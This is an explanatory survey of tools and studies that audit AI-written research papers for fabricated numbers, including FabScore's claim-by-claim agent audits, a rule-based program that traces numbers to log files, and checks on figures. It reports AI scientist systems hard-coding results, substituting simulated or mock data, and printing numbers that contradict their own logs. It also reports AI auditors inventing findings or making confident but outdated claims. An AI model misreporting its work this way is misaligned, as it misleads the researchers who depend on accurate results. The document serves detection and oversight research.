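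These models made a different kind of error from Luo's auditor. In a hand check of 20 papers, 94.6% of the discrepancies Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were real, but it found only 41.1% of the 129 known ones. One possible reason is that Luo's auditor was asked whether a specific fault was present, which encourages a "yes" answer, while an open request for discrepancies lets a model report only those it has high confidence in. However, *SciCoQA* compares methods with code, not reported numbers with logs.

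Dong ran such a check in November 2026. The study used 74 short scientific programs, each with its inputs, a run log, a result file and a one-paragraph report that noted the source of every number. Each package had a clean version and a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty versions the files disagreed, for example because the report had a flipped sign, two swapped digits or a value from another test case. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value into the log, result file and report.

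A program that followed the source notes caught all 49 disagreements and raised no false alarms. It caught none of the 25 consistent errors, because every file agreed in those cases. A language model caught 23 of those 25 over four readings, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of its 23 catches were partly luck, because they rested on bad arithmetic. It also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages, but 8 of those flags identified real mistakes that Dong had made in building them. Some of the false alarms in Luo's experiment may likewise have been fair complaints about other problems.

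Dong's packages were much easier to audit than a typical AI-written paper. The notes showed the program where to look, whereas in most papers finding the source is the hard part. The model could also check the answers because the calculations were small enough to do by hand. To check the accuracy of a trained image classifier, an auditor has to rerun the experiment or find the faulty line in the code.

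*VeriLoop* tests auditors on material closer to a real project folder. Yang and colleagues froze 16 folders of code, logs and reports, several of them based on Luo's symbolic task. Seven had defects, five of them planted, including a flipped sign and a hard-coded result. All three model auditors, from Anthropic and OpenAI, caught every planted defect on every reading. One of the two natural defects, those not planted, was harder to catch. A script had divided the errors for one segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset, which corrupted every error score in the report. Claude Sonnet missed it in all six readings, while the other two auditors caught it every time. These auditors look stronger than Luo's, but the evidence is limited because the test included only two natural defects.

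A program that traced numbers to the logs and scanned the code for suspicious patterns stopped five of the seven defective folders, one of them for the wrong reason. It also stopped two clean folders. In one, the report described a score as "1.4598 percentage points below" another, where the log had −1.4598. On 18 other reports, all sound, the program checked 289 decimals and wrongly flagged two. Yang and colleagues then ran it on seven showcase papers by the AI-Researcher system. In three of them, it found a total of 25 table values that were missing from the logs or higher than the logged results.

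Several simple checks together can catch more kinds of fault than any one alone. *XScientist* (2026) tested four checks on six kinds of fault planted in packages of research files. Each check caught between one and four kinds, and together they caught all six. But the designers chose the six kinds in advance, and an agent can make other kinds of mistakes.

Researchers already rely on newer models for this work. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, uses Claude Sonnet 5 to trace every reported number to the execution that produced it. An agent scores zero if it hard-codes a number or copies one from the original paper, so a false alarm would give a zero to an agent that had actually computed its results.

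In *SciCoQA*, models found fewer discrepancies as the paper and code got longer, and a real project may have far more logs than either Dong's or Yang's packages. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model asked to find absurd statements planted in real academic documents began to report ones it had made up when the workload got too heavy.

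## Coding agents that check papers claim by claim

Luo's auditor gave one verdict on a whole project, while FabScore gives a verdict on every number it finds in a paper's results. Chen and colleagues presented FabScore at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. FabScore gives the paper and its code to a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands. If the files aren't enough to tell whether a number is right, the agent can rerun the experiment.

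### How FabScore reaches a verdict

The agent works in four stages, which are extraction, static analysis, execution and verdict. During extraction, it lists every value in every table, then every figure, then any numerical result in the text of the results section that isn't already in a table. Its instructions, which Chen and colleagues published in full, exclude captions and settings such as the number of training rounds. The agent never checks a number that appears only in the abstract, and it counts a figure as one claim however many points it plots.

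In static analysis, the agent reads the code, logs and result files without running anything. It settles a claim if the files clearly support or contradict it. To verify a figure, the agent looks for the data behind the plot rather than relying on the finished image, which someone could have made separately.

If the evidence for a claim is missing but a script looks able to produce it, the claim goes on to execution, where the agent runs the smallest command that could test it. If a trained model or an intermediate file is missing, the agent must first try to recreate it with the project's own scripts, which the agent may not change. The agent takes these claims one at a time and leaves notes for the next session in a shared file.

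Each claim gets one of six verdicts. The table illustrates them with the invented image classifier, whose reported test accuracy is 91.4%.

| Verdict | Meaning | In the classifier example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, stored results or a new run support the claim | The result file has 91.4% as the test accuracy, and the code does what the paper describes |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | The script trained on generated images, not the photographs the paper names |
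| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper | The script never calls the distortion function, or simply sets the accuracy to 0.914 |
| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the number doesn't | The result file has a test accuracy of 89.7% |
| No code files | Nothing in the folder relates to the claim | The folder has no script or log for this classifier |
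| Insufficient evidence | Some files relate to the claim but don't settle it | A result file contains 91.4%, but no script shows what produced it |

The last two verdicts count as unverifiable. The agent may not call a claim fabricated just because its code is missing; it must find a visible contradiction. This rule protects honest authors who submitted incomplete files, but an invented number, like those in the first AI Scientist's made-up ablation tables, can also be marked unverifiable if no files contradict it.

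When a claim has several faults, the agent reports only the one that comes earliest in the workflow: data fabrication, then experiment fabrication, then result fabrication. For example, if the classifier's script skipped the distortion and the paper also reported 91.4% where the log had 89.7%, the verdict would be experiment fabrication, and the totals wouldn't include the mismatch with the log.

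### Three published cases

Chen and colleagues illustrate each type of fabrication with a real claim. One submission to the Agents4Science conference reported that its method for spotting anomalies in changing networks improved F1 by 15–30% on real datasets. The agent found no such comparison in the code, but it did find a script with four F1 scores (0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65) typed in next to the label "Our Method", and a comment about creating synthetic data for demonstration. Typed-in scores normally count as experiment fabrication, but the verdict here was data fabrication, presumably because the real data was also missing, which the priority rule puts first.

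Another submission to the same conference reported the success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% mentioned earlier, which was a fixed value plus random noise. The paper defined success rate as the share of episodes (attempts at a task) that reached the goal within a step limit. The agent compared the script with that definition and classified the result as experiment fabrication. A rerun with a different random seed would only have produced a slightly different number, which would look like ordinary variation between runs.

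The third case comes from FARS, a newer AI scientist system made by the company Analemma, and a program could have caught it with a simple lookup. One table cell gave the change in a true positive rate (the share of real cases a detector catches) as "~10pp", or about ten percentage points. The project's result file recorded 2.2 points for the same configuration, and no other result file had a value near ten. This was a result fabrication, specifically a not-found number. The program would still have needed a way to match that cell to the right entry and a rule for how much rounding the "~" allowed.

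### Results for 144 papers

Chen and colleagues used Claude Code to audit 30 papers each from The AI Scientist, FARS and MLR-Agent, the system that came with MLR-Bench. They also audited 54 submissions to Agents4Science, where an AI had to be the main author but people could help. Claude Code verified 50.0% of the claims, couldn't verify 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated in FabScore's broad sense.

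| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
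| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

According to the study's text, MLR-Agent is the source with the highest share of fabricated claims, but the study's chart shows a higher share for the rejected conference submissions.

The agent classed 11.7% of the claims in the accepted papers as fabricated, compared with 53.6% in the rejected ones. The accepted papers' rate is low partly because the agent couldn't verify over two-thirds of their claims. Of the claims it either verified or classed as fabricated, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones. At least one fabrication appeared in 16 of the 27 accepted papers and 22 of the 27 rejected ones. If acceptance were unrelated to fabrication, a gap at least that large in the number of papers would occur about 14% of the time.

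The study bases its statement that over 70% of real conference submissions contain fabrications on these 38 papers. Half of them were accepted papers, whereas *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference accepted only 48 of 253 complete submissions. Reweighting the sample to match that acceptance rate gives about 77%. Neither figure covers submissions without available code, which include 21 of the 48 accepted papers.

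Claims from the same paper often share a fault, because one hard-coded script can fill a whole table. The 38 conference papers had 1,027 flagged claims, an average of 27 each. A few papers with large tables can change the claim-level rates a lot, so the rates are less precise than they would be with 6,978 independent claims.

Chen and colleagues suggest that The AI Scientist, which had no data fabrications, did fairly well because its templates came with datasets and working code. They attribute FARS's low rate to newer models and a more elaborate design. Both explanations are plausible, but the systems also worked on different topics with models from different years, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

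### Numbers that contradict the logs

A minority of the flagged claims involved a number that went wrong between the log and the paper. The agent classed 1,174 claims as experiment fabrications, 99 as data fabrications and only 206 as result fabrications. Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used for the audit, sort the flags by cause. Of the result fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with stored logs or other artifacts. That is about 177 claims, or 2.5% of all the claims in the study.

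Placeholder results were about three times as common. In 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, or about 524 claims, a simulation or hard-coded value replaced part of the experiment. Comparing papers with result files would probably have missed most of these, along with many of the roughly 280 claims where the code calculated a metric with the wrong formula.

The 2.5% probably understates how often a paper contradicts its own records, because the priority rule hides some cases and many of the unverifiable claims had no record to contradict. A better comparison uses only the claims that the agent either verified or classed as result fabrications, since it had found no fault in the data or method behind them. Of these claims, 5.6% were result fabrications. The share was 0.4% for FARS, about 6% for The AI Scientist and MLR-Agent, 11% for the accepted conference papers, and 12% for the rejected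 ones.

The papers with human co-authors did worst on plain reporting. One possible reason is that some people submitted older result files than the ones used in the paper. An auditor would then see a contradiction even if the reported number was right.

### Precision and a ceiling on recall

Chen and colleagues tried two agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. To test the flags, the team had six AI researchers check them on 30 papers chosen at random from all the sources. Two experts judged each flagged claim separately and then agreed on a verdict. The positive verdict is "fabricated".

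| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 144 | 337 |
| Flags the experts confirmed | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Confirmed flags with the right type of fabrication | 83.8% | 92.2% |

The experts saw each agent's verdict and explanation while they judged the claim, which may have inclined them to agree. But they rejected 67 of Codex's flags in the same interface. Claude Code's precision looks high even allowing for some bias.

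Both of Claude Code's false alarms were claims it had labelled as result fabrications, so its precision for that type must be below 98.6%. It also gave that label to 18 claims where the experts found the fault in the experiment itself. Chen and colleagues think it tended to stop once it had found a conflict with the logs, and didn't look deeply enough at the code. This mislabelling matters little for checking whether a number matches its log, but it could lead someone fixing the system to correct the number and leave the faulty experiment in place.

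The study didn't measure recall, but the results put a rough ceiling on Claude Code's. The experts confirmed 270 of Codex's flags, so the 30 papers contained at least 270 real cases by their judgment. Claude Code found 142, which gives

recall ≤ 142 / 270 ≈ 53%.

If some of Claude Code's 142 weren't among Codex's 270, the total is larger and Claude Code's recall is lower. With no overlap, its recall would be at most 142/412, or 34%.

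The calculation assumes that the two agents' claims are comparable. Each agent may have drawn up its own list, and Codex could have split the same results into more claims, which would raise its count even if it found no extra faults. If the ceiling is right and the 30 papers are typical, the true share of fabricated claims in the full study would be closer to 40% than to 21.2%.

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit because false accusations are harmful. That makes sense for a published fabrication rate, but an editor who plans to have a person check every flag might prefer Codex, which found 128 more confirmed cases but also raised 65 more false alarms. In 54 of Codex's 67 false alarms, it reported an experiment fabrication when the experts thought the evidence was insufficient. Chen and colleagues have released their code with a setting to choose between the two agents.

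### Human reviewers with the same files

FARS also had a large human review, which offers a partial check on its very low fabrication rate. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each, and published the plans, code and logs behind them. In March and April 2026, 55 volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They had the code, logs and raw outputs, and were instructed to check the papers against them.

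The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). FabScore found fabrications in 3 of its 30 FARS papers (10%). The gap between these rates overstates the disagreement, because the reviewers could also flag invented references, faulty reasoning and poorly designed experiments. Only 21 reviews mentioned fabricated results, which is at most 15% of the papers. That is compatible with FabScore's 10%, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%.

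The reviewers probably missed some problems too. They flagged integrity problems in 47 reviews across 39 papers, so at least 31 of those papers had a flag from only one reviewer. Only about a third of all the reviewed papers had just one reviewer, so many of the papers with a single flag must have had a second or third reviewer who looked at the same files and flagged nothing.

FARS checks numbers against their source files while it writes, which may explain why so many of its claims held up. It also treats a negative result as a legitimate paper. That could make it less likely to invent data when an idea fails, although Tang and colleagues didn't test this. Despite the accurate reporting, reviewers gave the papers an average rating of 3.2 out of 10. None gave more than 6, and the most common complaint was weak experimental evidence.

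### What AI reviewers missed

AI reviewers at Agents4Science noticed few of the problems that FabScore later flagged. Bianchi and colleagues, who organized the conference, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 review every complete submission. Papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6 went on to a human expert. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, while Gemini gave 4.2. One Gemini review called a paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected cherry-picked results.

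Chen and colleagues had a language model search the reviews for criticism of each of the 1,027 flagged claims from the conference papers. It found criticism of 142 (13.8%).

| Type of fabrication | Claims flagged by FabScore | Also criticized by an AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 32.5% |

The reviewers did better on result fabrications than on experiment fabrications, probably because a wrong number often contradicts another number in the same paper. In one example from Bianchi and colleagues, R² was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in the table. Of the 49 reviews that caught a flagged claim, 31 caught it through a contradiction within the paper and only two through a mismatch with the code. A hard-coded result creates no such contradiction if the paper reports it consistently.

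The 13.8% is a harsh measure of the reviewers because a criticism counted only if it referred to the specific claim. A general complaint that the results looked simulated might not count for any cell in a table. The comparison also leaves out any real faults the reviewers caught and FabScore missed. It is still good evidence that ordinary AI review can't replace an audit of the code, since the reviewers missed about two-thirds of the result fabrications and nine-tenths of the experiment fabrications.

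### The conference's own code audits

Agents4Science also used AI to audit the code in each submission. Its *Paper Submissions* page lists the audit results beside the review scores. Claude Code wrote the audits in mid-October 2025, about a week before the conference. Each audit gives the whole submission an overall rating and has sections on matters such as completeness and code quality, but it doesn't give a verdict on every claim.

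The audits could be very effective when a submission included its outputs. Agents4Science's published audit of a paper about a long collaboration between a person and an AI compared five reported totals with the program's output. Four matched exactly, including a count of 1,082,182 words. The fifth was a time span of 37 days that someone had typed into the script, but the dates in the files suggested 38. The auditor also found no code to calculate the paper's reported rate of 17.2%. In Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for another submission, the auditor matched a reported F statistic of 78.68 to an output of 78.681736.

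Claude Code also found placeholder results. One submission used a language model to search for new catalysts and reported checking candidates with density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. According to the Agents4Science audit, the code set one such property, the formation energy, to −0.5 plus a random number between −0.3 and 0.3, and a comment in the script labeled the results "mock". In another *Audit Summary* from Agents4Science, the auditor questioned a result file in which all three test cases had perfect scores. Perfect scores can be real, so they justified a closer look but did not prove fabrication.

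Other submissions gave the auditor nothing to compare. The Agents4Science audit pointed out that one submission's folder for raw experiment data held only web pages listing file names. FabScore would also have had no stored results to check, although it could have tried to rerun the experiment.

The audits also contained serious mistakes. Claude Code, the auditor, gave a "high" risk rating to the submission mentioned earlier whose results were on an external website. One of the auditor's two critical complaints was that GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini didn't exist in OpenAI's public interface "as of January 2025", and it advised reviewers to ask whether the names were typos. OpenAI had released all four by August of that year, and the Agents4Science conference was using GPT-5 as one of its reviewers. Claude Code probably relied on its training data and didn't look the names up.

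The ratings are hard to compare across reports. In the audit of the human–AI collaboration, "high" meant a high level of concern in one place and high agreement between the paper and the code in another. The auditor gave an overall rating of "medium-high concern" but scored the authenticity of the results four stars out of five. It also dated the report October 2024, a year too early.

It isn't clear how much the audits affected which papers were accepted. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a borderline paper that passed a code audit and was accepted, but Bianchi and colleagues mention only the AI and human reviews when explaining how the committee chose papers. These reports show what a coding agent can find, but Bianchi and colleagues don't say how accurate the audits were.

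FabScore could repeat the mistake about model names. Under its instructions, a model or dataset counts as fabricated if it has never existed at the stated source, and the study attributes about 45 experiment fabrications to unavailable models or datasets. The agent is supposed to be more lenient if a name used to exist and has since disappeared. But a model released after the agent's training can look like an invented one unless the agent checks a current list.

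## An algorithm that matches each number to its source

In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues released a program that checks numerical claims against an agent's result files using fixed rules instead of a language model. A language model that audits papers can make unpredictable mistakes. A program with fixed rules can do less, but it gives the same answer every time and can show which file entry led to each verdict.

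*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) had earlier proposed that AI scientist systems save each claim as its own record, with a link to the logged value it is based on. A numeric checker would then mark a claim as unsupported if, for example, the draft reported a gain of 4.2 percentage points and the log showed a smaller one. The checker was only a design, and it needed records that most systems don't write. Alfaqeeh's program uses the files that agents already produce, so it has to work out which entry each number refers to.

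### Collecting the claims and the evidence

The program starts with the paper's source in LaTeX, the typesetting language the agents used. It pulls in any files that the main one includes, replaces macros with their stored values, and removes the bibliography. It would miss many numbers if it didn't replace the macros. One agent's trajectory in *Into the Unknown* (2026) includes a script that compares such macros with the results. For example, it checks whether `idRecL` equals a median relative error stored in a JSON file, rounded to three decimals.

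Next, the program extracts every number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent. It skips other whole numbers, since most of them are counts, indices or years. It also skips numbers with only one significant digit, which match too many unrelated values. For each remaining number, it stores the value, the number of decimal places, whether it is a percentage, and its context. The context is the surrounding 160 characters in running text, or the row label, column header and caption in a table.

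The program then lists every number in the agent's result files, which can be JSON, CSV, log or plain-text files. Each of these entries also gets a context, made up of the words in the file's path and the following:

| File type | Context stored with each value |
|---|---|
| JSON | The path of keys that leads to the value |
| CSV | The column header and the first fields of the row |
| Log | The whole line |

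The program ignores the paper's own source, rendered copies of the paper, LaTeX build logs, code and Markdown notes, because a number that the agent typed into its prose or code is not evidence that an experiment produced it. If the paper were in the index, every claim would perfectly match its own sentence. An early version indexed rendered paper text and build logs by mistake, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues corrected during development.

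Notes can also be out of date. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, found that AI writers sometimes copied a value from an old note that the data contradicted. Alfaqeeh's program would still accept a summary the agent saved as plain text, so someone building a similar tool might want to exclude those files too.

Finally, the program sets aside bulk data: JSON arrays of more than 20 numbers, CSV files of more than 200 rows, and log lines with more than 10 numbers. A paper's headline numbers are rarely copied directly from raw measurements, and bulk data contains many values that could match by chance.

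### Matching the value and scoring the context

A claim matches an entry if the entry's value rounds to the reported one. With v for the reported value, d for its number of decimal places and u for the recorded value, the condition is

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For most claims λ is 1. For a percentage the program also tries λ = 100, so that 91.4% can match a recorded 0.9138. Multiplying 0.9138 by 100 gives 91.38, which is within the permitted 0.05 of 91.4. The published version widens the limit by one part in a billion to allow for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

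Several entries may match, so the program scores each one by how many words its context shares with the claim's context. If C is the set of content words around the claim and E is the set around the entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the shared words. The denominator lowers the score when either context is long, because long contexts share words with almost anything. The claim's score, S, is the highest score among its matching entries outside bulk data.

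Suppose the paper on the invented image classifier contains the sentence "With the distortion, the classifier reaches a test accuracy of 91.4%", and the content words are *distortion*, *classifier*, *reaches*, *test* and *accuracy*. A file called `results/distortion` holds 0.914 under the key `test_accuracy`, which gives the words *results*, *distortion*, *test* and *accuracy*. The contexts share three words and contain six different words in total, so

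s = 3 / (√6 × √5) ≈ 0.55.

Scores in real papers are usually lower, because 160 characters of text contain more words. With 20 words around the claim and five around the entry, two shared words give a score of 0.09 and three give 0.14. The threshold for certification is 0.12, so contexts of these sizes must share at least three words.

### Decoys and verdicts

A good score can still be a coincidence. If a log prints the test accuracy after every round of training, many nearby values have the same words around them, and almost any plausible number would score well. The program therefore invents ten decoys for each claim. These are copies with the same context and a slightly different value:

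v + k × 10⁻ᵈ, for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10.

For 91.4%, the decoys run from 90.4% to 92.4% in steps of 0.2, leaving out 91.4% itself. The program drops any decoy whose sign differs from the claim's, then matches and scores the rest in exactly the same way as the real number. A decoy that matches nothing scores zero. The claim's p-value depends on how it ranks among them:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / (1 + number of decoys)

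If the real number beats all ten decoys, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one decoy ties with it, p rises to 2/11, or about 0.18. A threshold of 0.1 therefore requires the real number to beat every decoy.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Certified | S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1 |
| Untraced | No entry outside bulk data matches the value |
| Unattributed | A value matches, but the score or the p-value misses its threshold |

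Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed both thresholds before anyone labelled a claim. They later added two looser settings without a minimum score, one of which also lets a single decoy tie with or beat the real number. Human labels confirmed over 90% of the strict version's certifications, but it certified only about a third of the traceable claims.

### Two published examples

One agent's paper reported that a quantity called the half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The number has four decimal places, so a matching entry has to lie within 0.00005 of it. Two entries did. The better one had the value 0.87487 under the key `half_chain_entropy_bits`, and

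|0.87487 − 0.8749| = 0.00003.

Its score was 0.38, partly because a key names the quantity almost exactly as the sentence does. The ten decoys were spaced 0.0002 apart, five below the claim (0.8739 to 0.8747) and five above it (0.8751 to 0.8759). None scored as high as 0.38, so p was 1/11 and the program certified the claim. The human annotators also judged it traceable.

Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder working on raw sensor data. This value matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. The best match was a configuration setting for a training profile. It scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program left the claim unattributed. The annotators labelled it a wrong-source number.

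The second example was borderline, and it shows that result files contain settings as well as measurements. Settings tend to be round numbers like 0.1, which will match a reported value such as 0.1000 no matter how many trailing zeros the paper prints.

### Why a matching value proves little

The simplest way to check a number is to search the result files for it. To test how often this accepts a wrong number, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 1,351 claims and shifted the number in each by seven units in the last digit, so that 0.8749 became 0.8756. The search still found a match somewhere in the files for 88% of these wrong numbers.

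The rate is so high because a project folder contains so many numbers. If N recorded values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one matches an arbitrary number with d decimal places is

1 − (1 − 10⁻ᵈ)ᴺ

| Recorded values | Two decimals (0.87) | Three decimals (0.875) | Four decimals (0.8749) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
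| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real results cluster, for example around the accuracies of similar models, so a plausible number is more likely to match one by chance. Nguyen and Bagci also found chance matches in repositories that held thousands to hundreds of thousands of values. When they shifted every decimal number in a paper, most of the shifted numbers still had a plausible match.

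The other parts of Alfaqeeh's program remove most of these false matches. Ignoring bulk data reduced the share of wrong numbers accepted from 88% to 72%. Requiring a context score of at least 0.12 lowered it to 19%, and adding the decoy test lowered it to 1.3%.

Searching the files for a value is even less effective at catching wrong-source numbers, because these numbers are in the files by definition. In the human-labelled samples, this search accepted between 87% and 95% of the claims that had no proper support.

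The context score helps here, but it can miss a number taken from the wrong entry. Suppose the classifier's test accuracy was 89.7%, but the paper reports the validation accuracy, 91.4%, in its place. The only matching entry is `val_accuracy`, which shares *distortion* and *accuracy* with the sentence. Its score is 2 / (√7 × √5), or about 0.34, well above the threshold. If no decoy matches anything, the program certifies the wrong number. It considers only entries with a matching value, so it never compares `val_accuracy` with `test_accuracy`, which fits the sentence better but has a different value. An extra step could catch this kind of error by finding the best-fitting label first and then comparing its value with the claim.

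### Numbers the program can't check

Alfaqeeh's program ignores whole numbers, so it can't check many statements about how an experiment was done. For example, the language model that graded the submissions to *Into the Unknown* found a paper that claimed ten random seeds when nine had run, and the program would miss that error. It also ignores one-digit results such as an accuracy of 0.9.

The program can't read binary files or databases either. The AI Scientist-v2 saves its measurements as numerical arrays, so the program could check that system's papers only against the JSON summaries and logs. The formula converts a recorded fraction into a percentage but not the reverse, so a reported accuracy of 0.914 doesn't match a recorded 91.4. Like the program in Yang's test, this one would also miss a match when a paper reports a score as some number of points "below" another and the log records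 the difference as a negative number.

Numbers that the agent calculated while writing are a bigger problem, because papers contain many differences, averages and percentage changes. For example, the first AI Scientist correctly reported a 12.8% reduction. The logs held the two error values it was calculated from, but a program that only looks up stored values could not match the 12.8 unless the logs held that too.

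Nguyen and Bagci measured how badly this can affect a lookup. They randomly sampled 300 numbers that AI writers had added or changed while revising papers, and had two language models separately audit them against the raw data. Both models judged 13 of the numbers wrong and 193 correct. A lookup program that linked numbers to stored values through shared words caught only one of the 13 errors and flagged 22 of the correct numbers. Most of the new numbers were fresh calculations that no file contained. Alfaqeeh's is a different program and has a decoy test that this one lacked, but both depend on finding a stored value.

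Rerunning the calculation worked much better. Nguyen and Bagci had the model that wrote each draft supply a few lines of code to calculate each new number from the raw data. A program ran the code and compared the result with the printed value. It caught 12 of the 13 errors but also flagged 24 correct numbers. One of the errors was 15.04 rounded up to 15.1. The method only works if the writing model supplies the code, and it can pass a wrong number if the code calculates something slightly different from what the sentence describes. In one case, the paper reported 14 data series instead of 12 because the code had counted two variants of existing series.

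Alfaqeeh's program also misses some numbers that are in readable files. Among 37 such claims from the development sample, 13 had the right entry but scored just below the threshold, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words reduced the overlap. In another six, the decoys matched equally well, as happens in dense grids of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored best, often a log line or an entry with a generic key. Because of these misses, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending uncertified claims to a person rather than treating them as false.

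Large projects can be slow to check. The program keeps the recorded values in sorted order to find matches quickly, but the checks on 15 of the benchmark's 135 submissions still exceeded a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes.

### Checking figures

Alfaqeeh's program can't extract values from a curve or bar unless they are printed. Little published work compares figures with logged data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, describes checks on whether a figure faithfully shows its data as "weak and rarely closed". Existing tools mostly inspect the finished chart for legibility and plausibility, and don't recalculate the values it should show.

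Some systems use a language model to do the comparison. Miyai and colleagues instructed a reviewing agent to compare their system's text, tables and figures with JSON summaries of the experiments, but for the plots the agent relied on descriptions written by another model. *TVIR* (2026), a project on AI-written reports with charts, includes a prompt for finding contradictions between a chart and its cited sources. The model works from excerpts of those sources, not logs, and is instructed to disregard missing evidence, so an invented chart could pass if nothing in the excerpts contradicted it.

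Reading values from an image is still too imprecise to catch many errors. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,119 questions about figures in biology preprints whose authors had released the underlying data. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%. Even a check with a 2% tolerance would miss the classifier's false test accuracy, because 91.4% is only 1.9% higher than 89.7%.

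Models often reported the value of the nearest labelled tick on an axis. In one chart, the axis labels stopped at 4 and a bar extended to 4.99, yet eight of the 16 models answered 4. Logarithmic axes also caused large errors, because a small misjudgment of position can change the value a lot.

While checking the questions by hand, Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that didn't match their source data. In one, a bar ended at about 7.7 when the data gave 8.28. They suggest an automated check that finds the table behind a figure, recalculates the plotted value, and compares it with a model's reading of the image. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched the figure, not the table, in all eight cases, so the check could have caught the mismatches.

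The check would also raise many false alarms. At the 5% limit, GPT-5.6 Sol misread about 140 of the 1,119 values in the benchmark. If the check flagged those along with the eight real discrepancies, only about one flag in 19 would be right. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the check to choose figures for people to examine.

Much better precision is possible when a figure is stored as vector graphics, which record drawing instructions instead of pixels. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, recover the plotted numbers from the coordinates in those instructions. On an ordinary axis, a value v appears at the position

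u = av + b

and the axis ticks reveal a and b. If the ticks for 80 and 100 are at positions 50 and 250, then a is 10 and b is −750. A point at position 164 must therefore have the value (164 + 750) / 10 = 91.4. For a logarithmic axis, the same formula applies to the logarithm of v.

The precision depends on the plotting software and the file format. Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, stores point positions to ten decimal places in a PDF but only three in the older EPS format. In practice the tick labels are the main limit, and Sun and Xiao expect three to four significant figures overall. When they compared a larger set of recovered figures with the data their authors had released, the median error was about 0.09%, which would be small enough to distinguish 91.4% from 89.7%.

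The program checks its readings by redrawing the figure from the recovered values and comparing the new drawing instructions with the originals. A match shows that it recovered what the author plotted, but not that an experiment produced those values. Sun and Xiao didn't compare their results with experiment logs. Someone could pass the recovered numbers to a matching program like Alfaqeeh's, with the axis title and legend as context, but values with only three or four digits would again have many chance matches.

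If the files behind a plot are available, comparing them with the logs is more reliable than reading the image. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code answered 90.0% of questions correctly from figures and 97.4% from source tables, and using the tables cost about a quarter as much. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) describes an AI scientist system that writes plotting code to read the experiment's outputs, so an auditor can use the script to trace a plot back to the data. The auditor still has to read the script, since it could plot the wrong column or contain values that the agent typed in.

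## How well the algorithm and a language model agree with human labels

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled a sample of numbers by hand and had a language model judge the same numbers. Because the sample included both numbers their program had certified and numbers it had not, they could estimate both precision and recall, with "traceable" as the positive verdict. In contrast, the experts who checked FabScore for Chen and colleagues saw only flagged claims.

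### How the annotators labelled the numbers

The sample came from 18 of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*. One of the 18 had no numbers to extract. The team labelled 184 claims while developing the program and its labelling rules. After finalizing the program's settings, it labelled 72 more from eight new submissions.

For each claim, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, but not the program's verdict. The annotator could also open other files.

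| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result entry gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong-source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the artifacts supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Without the last group, 211 real results remain, and 53 of them are unsupported.

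A co-author independently labelled 48 of the 72 later claims. The two annotators agreed on 45, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This slightly overstates their agreement, because the first annotator had revised four labels after an AI assistant pointed out that they broke the written rules. Before those revisions, the two agreed on 41.

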